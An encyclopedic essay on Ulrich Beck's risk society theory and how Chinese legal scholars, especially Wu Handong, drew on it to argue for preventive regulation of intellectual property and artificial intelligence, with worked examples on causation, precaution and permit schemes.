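# Risk society theory in Chinese AI law scholarship

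## What Ulrich Beck argued in 1986 and after

"Risk society" (风险社会) is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's name for a society whose main conflicts concern dangers produced by its own industry, science and decisions. Beck introduced the term in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), which draws most of its examples from chemistry and nuclear power. The German edition sold about 60,000 copies in five years, according to the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne in their introduction to the English translation, *Risk Society* (1992). Chinese legal scholars later took up the theory, and some, including the intellectual property lawyer Wu Handong, have used it to argue that law should act on artificial intelligence before harm occurs. Beck's own proposals were mostly about other matters, so it is open to question how much of that conclusion was already in his work.

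### From sharing wealth to sharing danger

On Beck's account, people in industrial society fought over scarce goods such as income, schooling and property. They put up with smoke and poisoned rivers because the alternative was hunger. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the book's opening chapter, Beck (1986) argues that two developments have changed this in the rich countries. Rising productivity and the welfare state have reduced real need, and the same growth in productivity has released hazards on an unprecedented scale. Disputes over who gets the goods now overlap with disputes over who bears the harm. Beck thought West Germany had been entering the transition since the early 1970s at the latest, but added that "we do not yet live in a risk society".

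People could smell older hazards, which came from too little sanitary technology. Medieval streets stank, and a sailor who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century could choke on its fumes. Newer hazards come from industrial overproduction, and people cannot sense most of them. Someone whose tea contains the pesticide DDT cannot taste it and has to rely on a laboratory to detect it. This gives considerable power to whoever runs the tests and sets the thresholds, and Beck concluded that scientists, lawyers and the mass media hold key political positions in a risk society.

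The new hazards also cross national borders. Forests were dying in Norway and Sweden, which had hardly any heavily polluting industry of their own. Beck expected the hazards to cross class lines as well, through what he called a boomerang effect, in which they sooner or later strike the people who produce or profit from them. He later gave more weight to inequality. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) said the "first law" of world risk society is that catastrophic risk follows the poor.

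The last step in Beck's argument concerns insurance and matters most for law. An ordinary factory accident has a place, a date and a limited number of victims. An insurer can calculate a premium from past accidents, and money can roughly compensate for the loss. A reactor accident may injure people born years later and far away. Beck held that private insurers did not and could not cover nuclear plants, and that the methods science and legal institutions had used to calculate risk fail in such cases.

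The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who developed similar ideas largely independently, distinguished external risk, such as an earthquake, from manufactured risk, which human decisions and technology create. Giddens was more optimistic than Beck about manufactured risk, and regarded active risk-taking as a core element of a dynamic economy. Beck preferred the term "manufactured uncertainties", which he uses in *World at Risk*, a later statement of the theory. He called the wider process reflexive modernisation, in which the side effects of modern institutions' own success come back to confront and undermine them. "Reflexive" here refers more to this recoil than to reflection.

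### Ten lawful chimneys

Beck uses "organised irresponsibility" for situations in which many actors jointly cause a danger but the rules of proof and liability hold none of them responsible. His 1986 book describes the mechanism, and the phrase became the subtitle of *Gegengifte* (1988). Galantino, in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, emphasises decision-making in which nobody can any longer attribute cause and guilt to an identifiable agent.

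Suppose ten plants stand around a town, and each adds 30 micrograms of sulphur dioxide to every cubic metre of the town's air, for a total of 300. Each plant's permit allows it to add 40. Beck reports that children suffered pseudo-croup, a choking cough, surprisingly often at short-term levels of 200 micrograms, while German rules at the time allowed 400. Every plant is therefore within its permit and the town's air is within the legal limit, but the sulphur dioxide level is one and a half times the level at which Beck reports children became ill.

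Suppose that 20 of the town's 1,000 children would have had croup in an ordinary winter, but 35 have it this winter, and smoke caused the 15 extra cases. The parents of one sick child sue one plant. They must first prove that smoke, not an ordinary infection, caused their child's illness. The chance of that is 15 in 35, or about 43 per cent, so a court that asks only whether the claim is more likely true than false would have to dismiss it. Even if the parents proved that smoke was the cause, they would still have to show that this particular plant made the difference. Its owner can reply that without the plant the air would have held 270 micrograms, still well above 200. The other nine owners can truthfully say the same. All 35 families would therefore lose, including the 15 whose children did get croup from the smoke.

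The rules produce this result even though everyone can count the extra cases. The licensing authority examines each source separately. The claimant carries the burden of proof and must tie one defendant to one injury, and the defendant escapes liability by showing that the injury would have happened anyway. Compliance with the limit then helps the defendant a second time, as evidence of proper conduct. Beck saw strict proof of causation as a virtue in the laboratory, but argued that in court a higher standard of proof means that fewer risks have to be recognised and more of them accumulate.

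Beck notes that judges in Japan had begun to accept a statistical correlation between pollution levels and certain diseases as proof of cause, and had ordered several firms to pay very large sums. Under that rule, the 15 extra cases could be enough to make the plants pay. Germany moved partway toward this rule with its Environmental Liability Act of 1990, which presumes causation where a plant was capable of causing the damage. But the presumption does not apply if the plant was operated properly, so the ten owners would probably still avoid liability.

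### Law and the state as part of the problem

Beck had a low opinion of regulators, so his argument is not simply a call for a stronger one. He wrote that authorities could have banned or sharply restricted toxic chemicals long ago but instead kept licensing them with the support of science. His main example was the German decree on maximum amounts of pesticides in food. A legal limit prevents the worst harm, but it also makes everything below the limit officially harmless. Beck compared the outcome to a gang of poisoners who stand before their victim and tell the judge that each of them stayed under the permitted dose.

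Beck also objected to the decree on technical grounds. It set limits substance by substance, although people take in all the substances together and nobody had studied their combined effect. It left out whole families of toxins because they did not count as pesticides, and any substance not on the list could circulate freely. The limits were based on animal tests whose results differed widely. According to Beck's figures for the dioxin TCDD, it takes 10 to 20 times as much to harm a mouse as a guinea pig, and 3,000 to 5,000 times as much to harm a hamster as a guinea pig. Nobody knew where humans fell on that scale, so the legally binding limits relied on a guess.

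Beck also argued that responsibility was misplaced, because politicians, not businesses, answer for side effects that businesses cause and politicians do not control. This gives governments a strong reason to play down dangers. By 2006 he was making the point more generally, arguing that the public had come to see science, business and politics as sources of risk as well as managers of it.

### What Beck wanted done

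Beck's remedies begin with criticism of science, preferably by people who know some science themselves. He argued that outsiders can judge what the laboratories are preparing only when "medicine opposes medicine" and nuclear physics opposes nuclear physics. He wanted legal protection for dissent inside professions and firms, on the model of the right to strike, so that engineers could report the risks they see at work. Lay knowledge counts as well. Lash and Wynne describe British farm workers who complained that herbicides were making them ill. An official committee of toxicologists found no risk as long as makers and users followed the correct conditions. The farm workers knew that instructions got lost, that protective clothing was poor and that spraying went ahead in bad weather.

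Beck sketched an ecological version of the welfare state, with public insurance for illness from pollution and a change in the law to relieve victims of the burden of proving causation. This was one of several futures the book describes, and he warned that it could bring scientific authoritarianism and excessive bureaucracy.

Beck also wanted more people involved in technical decisions, and earlier. Proposals at the time included parliamentary checks on corporate technology, special "modernisation parliaments" of experts, and a place for citizens' groups in research planning. Beck sympathised with the aim but doubted the method, because he thought modern society had no central point from which a parliament could control it. He argued that much of what changes people's lives happens in "sub-politics", or political action outside parliament and government. This includes the work of citizens'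 movements, courts and professions, as well as corporate investment and laboratory research. He preferred to strengthen the critical side of sub-politics, with independent courts and media as its main supports. Parliament would set the legal framework and protect the rights already won.

### Precaution came from somewhere else

The precautionary principle (风险预防原则) is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against a serious possible harm. Later writers often mention it alongside Beck, but its history is separate and older. It grew out of the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in West German environmental policy of the early 1970s. In 1974, twelve years before *Risikogesellschaft*, the country's main clean-air statute, the Federal Immission Control Act, required operators of licensed plants to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment.

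International declarations then spread the idea to other countries. The Bergen Declaration of 1990, which *Responsibility in uncertain time* quotes, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone measures. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats the formula but adds that the measures are to be cost-effective and that states are to apply the approach according to their capabilities. Even the Bergen wording is modest, since it does not specify which measures to take.

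Beck's diagnosis does not by itself justify restricting a technology in advance. Even if he was right that the worst dangers escape calculation, a legislator could respond by banning the technology, making its producers prove it safe, widening liability after the event or opening the laboratories to critics. To choose restriction in advance, the legislator also has to believe that wrongly permitting a technology does more harm than wrongly restricting it, and that the authority doing the restricting can be trusted. Beck gave plenty of reasons to doubt that such an authority can be trusted. The nearest he came to precaution in 1986 was a preference for technologies that leave room to correct mistakes. Nuclear power failed this test because its waste binds people for generations, while decentralised energy supply passed it. The test depends on whether mistakes can be reversed, so a society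 could apply it even to a danger it fully understood.

Beck's theory is even further from risk-based regulation, which imposes stricter duties on activities with higher estimated risk, often in tiers. Someone has to estimate the risks, set the boundaries between tiers and decide that anything below the lowest boundary needs little or no control. Beck attacked these same steps in his criticism of the pesticide decree. A tiered statute could still draw on his work, and might be better for it, but it would need an argument that he did not provide.

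Beck was uneasy about precaution when he came to write about it. In the 2006 lecture he followed the French scholar François Ewald, who held that compensation no longer makes sense once damage is irreversible and that precaution through prevention replaces it. Officials then have to act on suspicion and imagination as well as evidence, which Beck thought blurs the line between rationality and hysteria. Politicians have an incentive to overreact, because doing too little hurts them more than doing too much. His example was the Iraq War, which its supporters defended partly as a way of keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Nobody knew whether that danger was real, so going to war and doing nothing both rested on ignorance. Beck contrasted a laissez-faire philosophy, which treats a thing as safe until someone proves it dangerous, with a precautionary one, which treats nothing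 as safe until someone proves it harmless. He described the conflict between them without settling it. He mentioned artificial intelligence here only in passing, alongside genetic engineering, as a technology that could put the means of war into private hands.

### Insurance and the choice of dangers

Critics have easily challenged Beck's claim about insurance because it is factually wrong. Since 1957 American reactor operators have bought private cover from a pool of insurers under the Price-Anderson Act. The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle made a similar point in 2004 about terrorism, which insurers continued to cover after September 2001 with government backing. If the risk society begins where insurance ends, many catastrophes fall outside it. Beck's defenders can reply that these policies have ceilings, that the law caps the operators' liability, and that the state or the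 victims bear the remaining losses. Beck also changed the test in 2006 from whether anyone will insure a harm to whether money can make it good. The reply succeeds, but the new test is harder to apply than looking up whether a policy exists, because people will keep disagreeing about which losses are beyond repair.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a deeper difficulty in *Risk and Culture* (1982), four years before Beck's book. Every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and it picks out those that fit its moral order and its habits of blame. On this view alarm about reactors may reveal more about the people alarmed than about reactors. A British colleague once put a blunter version to Beck, asking whether the theory did not have a "German taste" of security and wealth. (A few months later, Beck liked to add, Britain had its crisis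 over BSE, or mad cow disease.)

Beck answered that earlier societies blamed misfortune on gods, demons or nature, while modern ones blame it on decisions, for which someone can in principle be held responsible. He accepted that societies select their dangers and made this part of his theory, saying in 2006 that those with the power to define risks can minimise them for themselves and maximise them for others. This is a good answer to Douglas and Wildavsky, but it is hard to reconcile with the alarm of the 1986 book. Beck even said that whether the world is objectively safer than before is irrelevant, since the anticipation of disaster compels people to act either way. That position may be enough for a sociologist, but it gives very little help to a legislator who wants to restrict a technology before it has hurt anyone and must decide which anticipated disasters justify a statute.

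## How Chinese lawyers adopted the theory before AI

Chinese readers first met Beck's theory through translations. The legal scholar Hu Yantao (胡彦涛), in *风险刑法的理论错位* ("The theoretical misplacement of risk criminal law", 2016), dates the start to 2001, when Chinese publishers brought out Giddens's *Runaway World* and a book of conversations with Beck. The journal *Marxism and Reality* (马克思主义与现实) then published an essay by Scott Lash in 2002, Beck's "From industrial society to risk society" in 2003, his speech to the Russian parliament on the world after 11 September in 2004, and an interview with him in 2005. *Risk Society* came out in Chinese in 2004, eighteen years after the German original. Sociologists took up the theory first, followed by scholars of criminal law and tort.

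### A theory from rich countries

Beck had tied the risk society to countries where productivity and the welfare state had already reduced real need. China was still industrialising, but in the 2005 interview, which Hu quotes, Beck said that enormous social change was taking it into a risk society, perhaps even a high-risk one. Hu thinks Beck was speaking loosely and meant only a society with more and more risks. For a country to be a risk society in Beck's stricter sense, its people must also have begun to doubt science and progress.

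In *风险刑法理论的批判与反思* ("Critique of and reflection on risk criminal law theory"), Nan Lianwei (南连伟, 2012), then a master's student in Beijing, thought the present better fit the first phase Beck had described. In that phase, the new hazards already exist, but institutions and most people's faith in growth still belong to industrial society. Nan pointed out that China was building more nuclear power stations than any other country and that the Fukushima accident had not slowed it down.

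This works for the hazards, since fallout does not depend on national income, but less well for the politics. The "risks" Chinese criminal lawyers listed in these years included mining disasters, unpaid wages and the gap between rich and poor. Disputes over unpaid wages are about who gets the money, a kind of conflict Beck assigned to industrial society. He allowed that conflicts over wealth and over risk overlap, but he was describing countries where scarcity was disappearing.

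### A criminal law for the risk society

The legal debate began in 2007, when Lao Dongyan published "Public policy and the criminal law of the risk society" (公共政策与风险社会的刑法) in *Social Sciences in China*. Two years earlier, *Marxism and Reality* had published an essay by the German criminal lawyer Urs Kindhäuser on the dangers of a "security criminal law", but according to Nan hardly any criminal lawyers responded to it.

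Lao argued that technology had multiplied man-made hazards and that public policy against them was reshaping criminal law. Under traditional doctrine, the state punishes people who are to blame for a harm. In the law she described, it punishes mainly to deter, and so to control risk. People can be convicted at an earlier point, more kinds of conduct are criminal, and more people can be held liable. The rules of causation change, and presumptions play a larger role. Beck had wanted to relax proof of causation to help sick people claim compensation, but in a criminal trial the same change helps the prosecutor. According to Hu, Lao later called her work a descriptive account of how doctrine changes along with society.

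Chen Xiaoming (陈晓明, 2009), in *风险社会之刑法应对* ("The criminal law response to the risk society"), proposed keeping the traditional criminal law and adding a separate "risk criminal law" to fill its gaps. He admitted that the new branch would challenge basic principles and carry great risks. He also dated Beck's book to 1985 and said that Chernobyl had inspired it, which is impossible because the reactor exploded in April 1986. In 2011 the Eighth Amendment to the Criminal Law made dangerous driving a crime, and the legislature seemed to support the movement.

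Some of the resistance to the theory came from ordinary criminal law doctrine. In *结果无价值论之展开* ("Developing the harm-based theory of wrongfulness"), Li Hong (黎宏, 2008) noted that Germany and Japan had started to protect abstract interests, such as public order, and to punish preparation and possession. Chinese statutes define crimes by quantity as well as by kind, so the result of an act largely decides whether it is criminal. Li concluded that China had even more reason to keep harm central to wrongfulness.

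In a 2011 article, Zhang Mingkai disputed the sociology itself rather than anyone's reading of Beck. He argued that the risk society may be a product of culture or government rather than a real condition of society. He gave seven reasons for thinking that man-made risk had not grown, and pointed to how science had reduced hunger, disease and the dangers of seafaring. His objection is close to the one Douglas and Wildavsky had raised against alarm about technology. If Zhang was right, Beck's premise was false and criminal law had nothing new to respond to.

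In 2011 Chen Xingliang thought criminal law could do something about the new risks, as long as it punished nobody without both a prior statute and personal fault. By 2014 he had changed his mind. He now argued that the risks of the risk society are technological ones that nobody can foresee or control, so criminal law cannot deal with them at all. He wrote that the advocates of risk criminal law had stretched the meaning of "risk" and built their theory on industrial accidents.

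Nan had made the same charge in 2012, after going through the texts to support it. Lao's 2007 article lists modern man-made risks, from computer viruses and nuclear radiation to traffic accidents, genetically modified food, pollution and rising crime. The list is her own, but the sentence after it comes from Beck. Later authors copied the whole passage and attributed it to Beck and Giddens. But traffic accidents are ordinary, insurable risks, the kind Beck had contrasted with his new hazards, which come from activities that every competent authority has approved.

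Hu used food to explain the difference between a danger and a risk. Someone who sells food that falls below the legal safety standard and could poison people creates a danger that a court can punish. Genetically modified food is a risk in Beck's sense because, in Hu's view, the existing standards cannot settle whether it is harmful, so a court has no standard by which to judge the seller's conduct. Once the authorities adopt a stricter standard, breaking it becomes an ordinary danger. Criminal law therefore applies only after others have decided what counts as safe.

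Nan and Hu are right about Beck, and after them nobody could argue directly from "we live in a risk society" to "we should punish earlier". But they did not show that earlier punishment is wrong. A legislature can have good reasons to punish drunk drivers before they hit anyone, and Nan was willing to discuss reform if someone first showed that accidents were getting worse and that the existing law could not cope. Nan also gave law a smaller role than Beck did, holding that criminal law could not remove the new hazards and that science and politics had to reform themselves first, whereas Beck had counted independent courts among the main supports of that reform. Still, Nan asked whether criminal law protects people from being poisoned or only from being poisoned too much, a question Beck would have recognised from his own attack on pesticide limits.

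The dispute over risk criminal law continued, though partly in different terms. In *预防刑法的扩张及其限度* ("The expansion of preventive criminal law and its limits"), He Ronggong (何荣功, 2017) wrote instead of "preventive criminal law", which he thought unavoidable but wanted to limit through the constitution and by requiring a danger to some legally protected interest. Lao (劳东燕, 2016) still wrote in terms of a risk society in *能动司法与功能主义的刑法解释论* ("Judicial activism and the functionalist theory of criminal law interpretation"), which recommended that courts read criminal statutes by their purpose and consequences, partly so that the law could adapt to such a society. Zhou Weiming (周维明, 2025) still discussed risk criminal law in *对刑法学的社会学知识转型的若干思考* ("Some thoughts on the sociological turn in criminal law scholarship"), a review of what criminal lawyers could learn from sociology.

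### Wu Handong and the risks of intellectual property

The issue of *Legal Research* (法学研究) that printed Nan's critique also contained *知识产权的制度风险与法律控制* ("Institutional risk and legal control of intellectual property") by Wu Handong (吴汉东, 2012), an intellectual property scholar at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. While the criminal lawyers had asked how law should respond to risk, Wu asked how much risk intellectual property law itself produces.

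Wu described modern risk as endogenous, global and diverse. It is endogenous because human decisions and systems have overtaken nature as its main source, and diverse because it takes economic, political and cultural forms. From the first feature, he distinguished institutional risk (制度化风险), which rules and decisions produce, from technological risk (技术性风险), which comes from the technology that the rules protect. His example of institutional risk is a developing country that adopts strong intellectual property law under foreign pressure. Such a country has not had the slow build-up that rich countries had, its officials are inexperienced, and its public does not accept the rules, so breaking them becomes normal. Gene patents illustrate technological risk, since the law rewards the inventor but has almost no means of dealing with the invention's later effects.

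He then looked for both kinds in four fields. In culture, international rules protect original works but not the communities whose songs, dances and medicines supply the material. Wu reported that American programmes made up 60 to 80 per cent of television in many developing countries. In ecology, the international rules he described let applicants patent a biotechnology regardless of where its genetic material came from. By his figures, developing countries hold 80 per cent of the world's biological resources, while developed countries control 95 per cent of biotechnology patents. In genetic technology, he listed the loss of species, genetic discrimination, and doubts about modified food. On computer networks, copying was so common that copyright law had little practical force, and the digital locks meant to enforce it could also shut out lawful readers. Wu added the digital divide, because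 rich countries and their companies owned most of the core technology.

Nan's objection to the criminal lawyers also applies to part of Wu's argument. Television imports and patent shares are complaints about who gains from trade, and few people would call them dangers in Beck's sense. But Wu was closer to Beck than the criminal lawyers were in recognizing that lawful conduct can cause harm. Drunk drivers break the law, but a company that patents a gene from another country's plants may have fully complied with patent law, and that country's loss comes from the law working as its drafters intended.

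Wu based his remedies on three principles. The first is that lawmakers should unite value rationality, which concerns ends, with instrumental rationality, which concerns means, two terms he took from Max Weber. Lawmakers would then treat intellectual property as a tool for public benefit and ask whether formally equal rules have unequal results. The second is that rights and powers should carry responsibility, for owners and even more for governments. The third is that legal control should go together with technical regulation, by which Wu meant statutes, policies and ethical rules that govern a technology from the laboratory to its use.

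Some of his proposed reforms would narrow private rights, and others would bypass them. He discussed protecting traditional knowledge through existing rights or a separate system, and wanted the law to secure the public domain, which private claims had been shrinking. He welcomed open access to research and Creative Commons licences, under which authors let others use their work on stated conditions. He also suggested that the state could pay a patent holder the social value of an invention and then release the invention to everyone, which he thought suitable for medicines. Alternatively, the state could give inventors a prize and leave the invention free to use from the start.

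### What Wu took from Beck, and what he took from others

Wu drew on Beck for his argument as well as his title. He wanted the makers of a technology, the experts who assess it and the officials who set policy all to be held responsible, and said this was to prevent organised irresponsibility. He described open access and Creative Commons as sub-politics, citing Beck for the term. He also wanted the public to have information about new technologies and take part in decisions about them. However, his remedy for organised irresponsibility is incomplete, because it makes more people responsible without changing the rules of proof that, in Beck's account, let polluters escape responsibility. Some of the responsibility Wu had in mind was also only moral.

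Wu described the risk society as a theoretical summary and vivid description of the problems of the age, not a historical period or a stage that a particular country has reached. He presented this as the theory's own position, but it departs from Beck. Chen Xiaoming had read Beck as describing a stage, and in a passage that Hu quotes, Beck called the risk society a stage of modernity in which the threats produced by industrialisation begin to dominate. Wu's version is convenient for Chinese lawyers because they no longer have to show that China has passed through industrial society. But Beck also used the stages to explain why the old methods of control had stopped working, and without that explanation it is easier to assume that better law will be enough.

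Wu began with Beck's charge that legal institutions help to produce risk and to hide the truth about it. On the next page he quoted Beck as saying that the value of law lies in regulating technically manageable risks down to the last detail. Beck's argument, however, rested on the risks that are not technically manageable. Wu conceded that statutes alone could do little against the misuse of genetic technology, but still made legal reform the main remedy. He said much less than Beck about why anyone should trust the state to carry it out.

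Wu's footnotes help explain the shift. He cited the Chinese editions of Beck's books and the translations in *Marxism and Reality*, but he took several working ideas from Chinese authors. He credited the pairing of institutional and technological risk to a 2005 review of risk society theories by the political scientist Yang Xuedong. Wu's confidence in law owes much to Yang Chunfu's "A jurisprudential reading of the risk society" (风险社会的法理解读, 2011), from which he quoted the formula that law should dissolve and absorb risk. He also drew on Yang Chunfu for the contrast between the certainty of law and the uncertainty of risk.

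Wu wrote that the main way to avoid risk is to prevent it beforehand, starting with regulation of the research itself, rather than repair the damage afterwards. Here too he drew on another scholar's work, citing a 2011 article by Liu Tieguang on the foundations of technical regulation, which builds on a critical theory of technology. He did not cite Beck on this point, and he gave no separate argument for preferring prevention to wider liability. He expected expert assessors and an informed public to judge side effects that had not yet appeared, but did not say whose view should prevail if they disagreed.

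## Wu Handong's 2017 article on AI and the debate around it

Five years after his article on intellectual property, Wu Handong published *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* ("Institutional arrangements and legal regulation in the age of artificial intelligence") in the fifth issue of *Science of Law* (法律科学) for 2017. Other lawyers were citing it within a year. They drew on it mainly to discuss whether a robot can be a legal person and how early the law should act against danger.

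### A robot is still a thing

Wu wanted lawyers to start from the difficulties of existing law and then create "social norms", a broader term than statutes, that would help AI develop in a healthy and orderly way. He expected these norms to promote the technology as well as restrain it. Ma Changshan (马长山, 2018) quotes this passage in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet").

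One difficulty is that civil law divides the world into persons, who hold rights, and things, which persons hold rights over. Wu described the traditional rule as treating whatever is not human and has no mind or will as a thing, with an unbridgeable gulf between things and persons. A robot that trades shares or drives a car strains this division, because it does what only persons used to do. Wu nevertheless classed robots as things, according to Zhang Min and Li Qian (张敏, 李倩, 2018) in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Safety risks of AI applications and their legal prevention and control"). A robot is neither a living human being nor a company with a will of its own. Persons control it, so it does not qualify for independent legal status. Ma borrowed Wu's description of the gulf but argued that it was closing and that robots would inevitably become legal subjects.

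Wu's answer has a practical advantage, because makers and owners cannot pass the blame to a robot that cannot be a defendant. But it does little about what Beck called organised irresponsibility, because the victim still has to prove which person was at fault. Ma gives the example of a self-driving car crash to which the manufacturer, the software company, the programmers and the owner may all have contributed. Hundreds or thousands of people may have written the software, which constantly changes. All of them may be sued without anyone being held responsible. This is the same difficulty as in the example of the ten lawful chimneys, although Ma took the point from the German writer Christoph Kucklick, not from Beck.

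### How small a danger should the law prevent?

Zhang and Li also attribute to Wu a strong principle of prevention. They report him as saying that legal research on the risk society centres on legal institutions and legal order, and that legal rules should regulate and prevent even a trifling source of danger or an unlikely disaster. They use no quotation marks, and their page reference does not fit the article (pages 128 to 136), so the exact wording may be theirs rather than Wu's.

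The principle goes well beyond the precautionary principle in the Bergen and Rio declarations, which applies only to serious or irreversible damage. *人工智能发展的潜在风险及法律防控监管* ("Potential risks of AI development and their legal prevention and supervision"), an article in a journal of Beijing University of Technology, is closer to those declarations. It argues for early legal control because AI may do irreversible harm to society and humankind. That is a better reason for acting early, since a court can award damages afterwards, but this does very little when the harm is irreparable.

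The stronger principle assumes that the extra harms it prevents are worse than the loss of the harmless uses it blocks. Suppose companies propose 1,010 new uses of AI, of which 1,000 are harmless and 10 would do damage. A moderate regulator stops 9 of the 10 and wrongly stops 50 harmless ones. A stricter regulator, who acts on the slightest suspicion, stops all 10 but also stops 400 harmless ones. The extra strictness prevents one more harmful use and blocks 350 more harmless ones, so it is justified only if that one harm is worse than the loss of 350 useful products. An autonomous weapon that escaped control might well be that bad, but a trivial danger could not be.

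On a milder reading of Wu, legal prevention could consist of keeping records, testing a product before sale or taking out insurance, rather than a ban. These measures cost less and fit his wish for norms that help AI to develop. But legislators could then no longer use the principle to decide how strict to be, and their decision would still depend on the costs.

Wu adds the premise that the legal order can recognise dangers in time and contain them without unacceptable sacrifices. He could not have got this from Beck, whose account of how authorities licensed toxic chemicals suggests the opposite. In his attack on risk criminal law, Nan had described the risks Beck meant as global, unknown, systemic and two-sided. Unknown and two-sided risks are a problem for Wu's premise, because officials cannot look for early signs of a danger that nobody has yet imagined, and preventing a two-sided risk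 means giving up something of value.

Wu's confidence in prevention may have come from a Chinese tradition. In *论预防型法治* ("On the preventive rule of law"), Huang Wenyi (黄文艺, 2024) argues that Chinese preventive law grew from a long native tradition of preventive governance, combined with the risk society and the technological revolution. On this account, Chinese lawyers could draw on a habit of prevention before they read any German sociology. Huang approves of preventive law but is concerned that it has greatly enlarged the range of legal powers, duties, liabilities and offences. He therefore wants limits on preventive powers, a fair distribution of preventive duties, and review and monitoring of the whole system. These safeguards address Beck's distrust of regulators better than the principle that Zhang and Li attribute to Wu.

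### Beck and Wu compared

The table compares Beck with Wu's two articles. The last column is based on what other lawyers quoted or reported from the 2017 article, so it shows the argument as they presented it.

| | Beck | Wu in 2012 | Wu in 2017, from later citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | Industry, science and the institutions that approve them | Rules and decisions, and the technology they protect | A technology that existing law does not fit |
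| Law and the state | Helped create the danger and hid responsibility for it, though independent courts could help correct this | Helped create the danger, but legal reform is the main remedy | Legal rules regulate and prevent danger |
| Who decides | Experts, under challenge from other experts and from outsiders | Officials and expert assessors, with an informed public | Lawmakers, by implication |
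| Public participation | Central, through sub-politics | Present, through access to information, a part in decisions, and sub-politics | No mention |
| Step to precaution | Described the dispute without settling it | Prefers prevention, beginning with research, to repair | Even slight or unlikely dangers call for legal prevention |

The largest change is in the role of the public, which appears in the AI debate's version of the theory mostly as something for the law to protect. Neither Ma nor Zhang and Li reported anything about participation or sub-politics when they cited the 2017 article. This omission is some evidence of how the theory entered the debate, but only weak evidence about Wu's own views, since a lawyer looking for support on robot personhood has no reason to quote a passage on participation.

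The change was not inevitable. *風險社會理論下新興科技風險治理框架之建構研究* ("Constructing a risk governance framework for emerging technology under risk society theory"), a doctoral thesis by Liao Chen-Hsu (廖晨旭, 2025) at Taiwan's National Chengchi University, also starts from risk society theory and applies it to AI. Liao includes participation as one of the framework's five basic elements, alongside risk analysis, the handling of knowledge, institutional adjustment and legitimacy.

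### The State Council had already called for prevention

By the time Wu's article appeared, preventing the risks of AI was official policy. The State Council's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), dated 8 July, is the Chinese cabinet's strategy for leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan warns that AI may change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge international relations. It tells officials to strengthen "forward-looking prevention" and keep the development of AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

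The State Council set its targets for AI regulation and industry growth on the same timetable. It wanted ethical norms and rules for some areas by 2020. By 2025 it wanted a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI. It wanted a fuller system by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow to more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, more than 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030.

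The plan's stated reasons are international competition, economic growth, national security and social stability, which have little to do with Beck. Among the benefits it lists is AI's ability to detect changes in what the English translation calls "group awareness and psychology", so that the authorities can respond in time. Beck would have treated this as a new hazard created by the state. The State Council saw it as a way to maintain order, and thought the dangers came from AI as a "disruptive technology".

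The dates also make it unlikely that Wu's article influenced the plan, since the fifth issue of a bimonthly journal comes out in the autumn. His 2012 call for prevention was early enough to have influenced it, but concerned patents, gene technology and copyright. There is stronger evidence that the plan influenced legal scholarship. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in AI legal research"), the criminal lawyer Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019) wrote that criminal law scholarship on AI had grown explosively since 2017, perhaps because of the policy signal in the plan. Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("On the legal personality of intelligent robots"), cited the government's interest in brain science as a reason to study whether robots could be persons. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should study and prevent the potential risks of AI and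 do more research on its legal, ethical and social problems.

Scholars who wrote about preventing AI risks were therefore working on something the leadership had asked for. Risk society theory gave them an academic argument for a policy that already existed. The theory could still have shaped the policy's details, since the State Council had not specified which uses should need permission, who should grant it or what should happen when a precaution fails.

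### Permits, prior review and freedom for platforms

Zhang and Li offered one of the first detailed answers. They sorted the dangers of AI by whom they threaten: humanity (autonomous weapons and loss of control), society (unemployment and damaged relationships), or individuals (accidents and leaks of private data). They then proposed three legal categories for the uses of AI.

Companies could develop and sell AI for most uses without permission. A negative list would name the exceptions. Restricted uses would need official approval and have to meet safety standards first. These include machines with emotions or self-awareness, which Zhang and Li thought could be valuable as companions for lonely people or in treating autistic children. Prohibited uses would include autonomous weapons and artificial brains that might destroy or overthrow humanity, though laboratories could still study the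 brains. Zhang and Li compared this to cloning, where the law forbids copying a person but may allow the same technique for growing an organ.

This scheme is more moderate than the principle Zhang and Li attributed to Wu. A lawmaker bound to prevent even trifling dangers could not exempt most uses from approval. Zhang and Li also feared that a self-aware machine would regard humans as alien and threaten their survival, yet they would license such machines for care work because they saw a benefit. They were weighing risks against benefits, which is a sensible way to draft a negative list but does not follow from that principle.

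Zhang and Li cite Wu when they mention the risk society and never cite Beck. To argue that safety is the core value of the law, they rely on Hobbes, Bentham, the legal philosopher Edgar Bodenheimer and the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Their account of liability is also less careful than Beck's. They write that nobody was liable when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, because the human driver was not driving and the system was not a legal subject. But ordinary law did hold someone responsible in this case. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the company settled with the victim's family.

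Ma wanted to build risk control into the legal system but use it selectively. He proposed reviewing the programs of intelligent robots in advance, to stop developers from planting malicious code, and having the law intervene earlier in some important high-risk fields. For online platforms, however, he wanted companies such as Taobao and Tencent to write detailed rules for their own services, while the state set the general direction and punished violations afterwards instead of preventing them. He thought legislation was too slow and too uniform for millions of individually tailored transactions.

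Ma's best example of danger is Colorado's public benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers at a private company put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and thousands of people were treated unfairly as a result. In Wu's terms, this would be as much an institutional risk as a technological one, since the harm came from officials applying what they took to be the law. A permit system for private companies would not have prevented it. For opaque algorithms, Ma proposed audits and more openness, so that people who doubted a result could inspect the algorithm.

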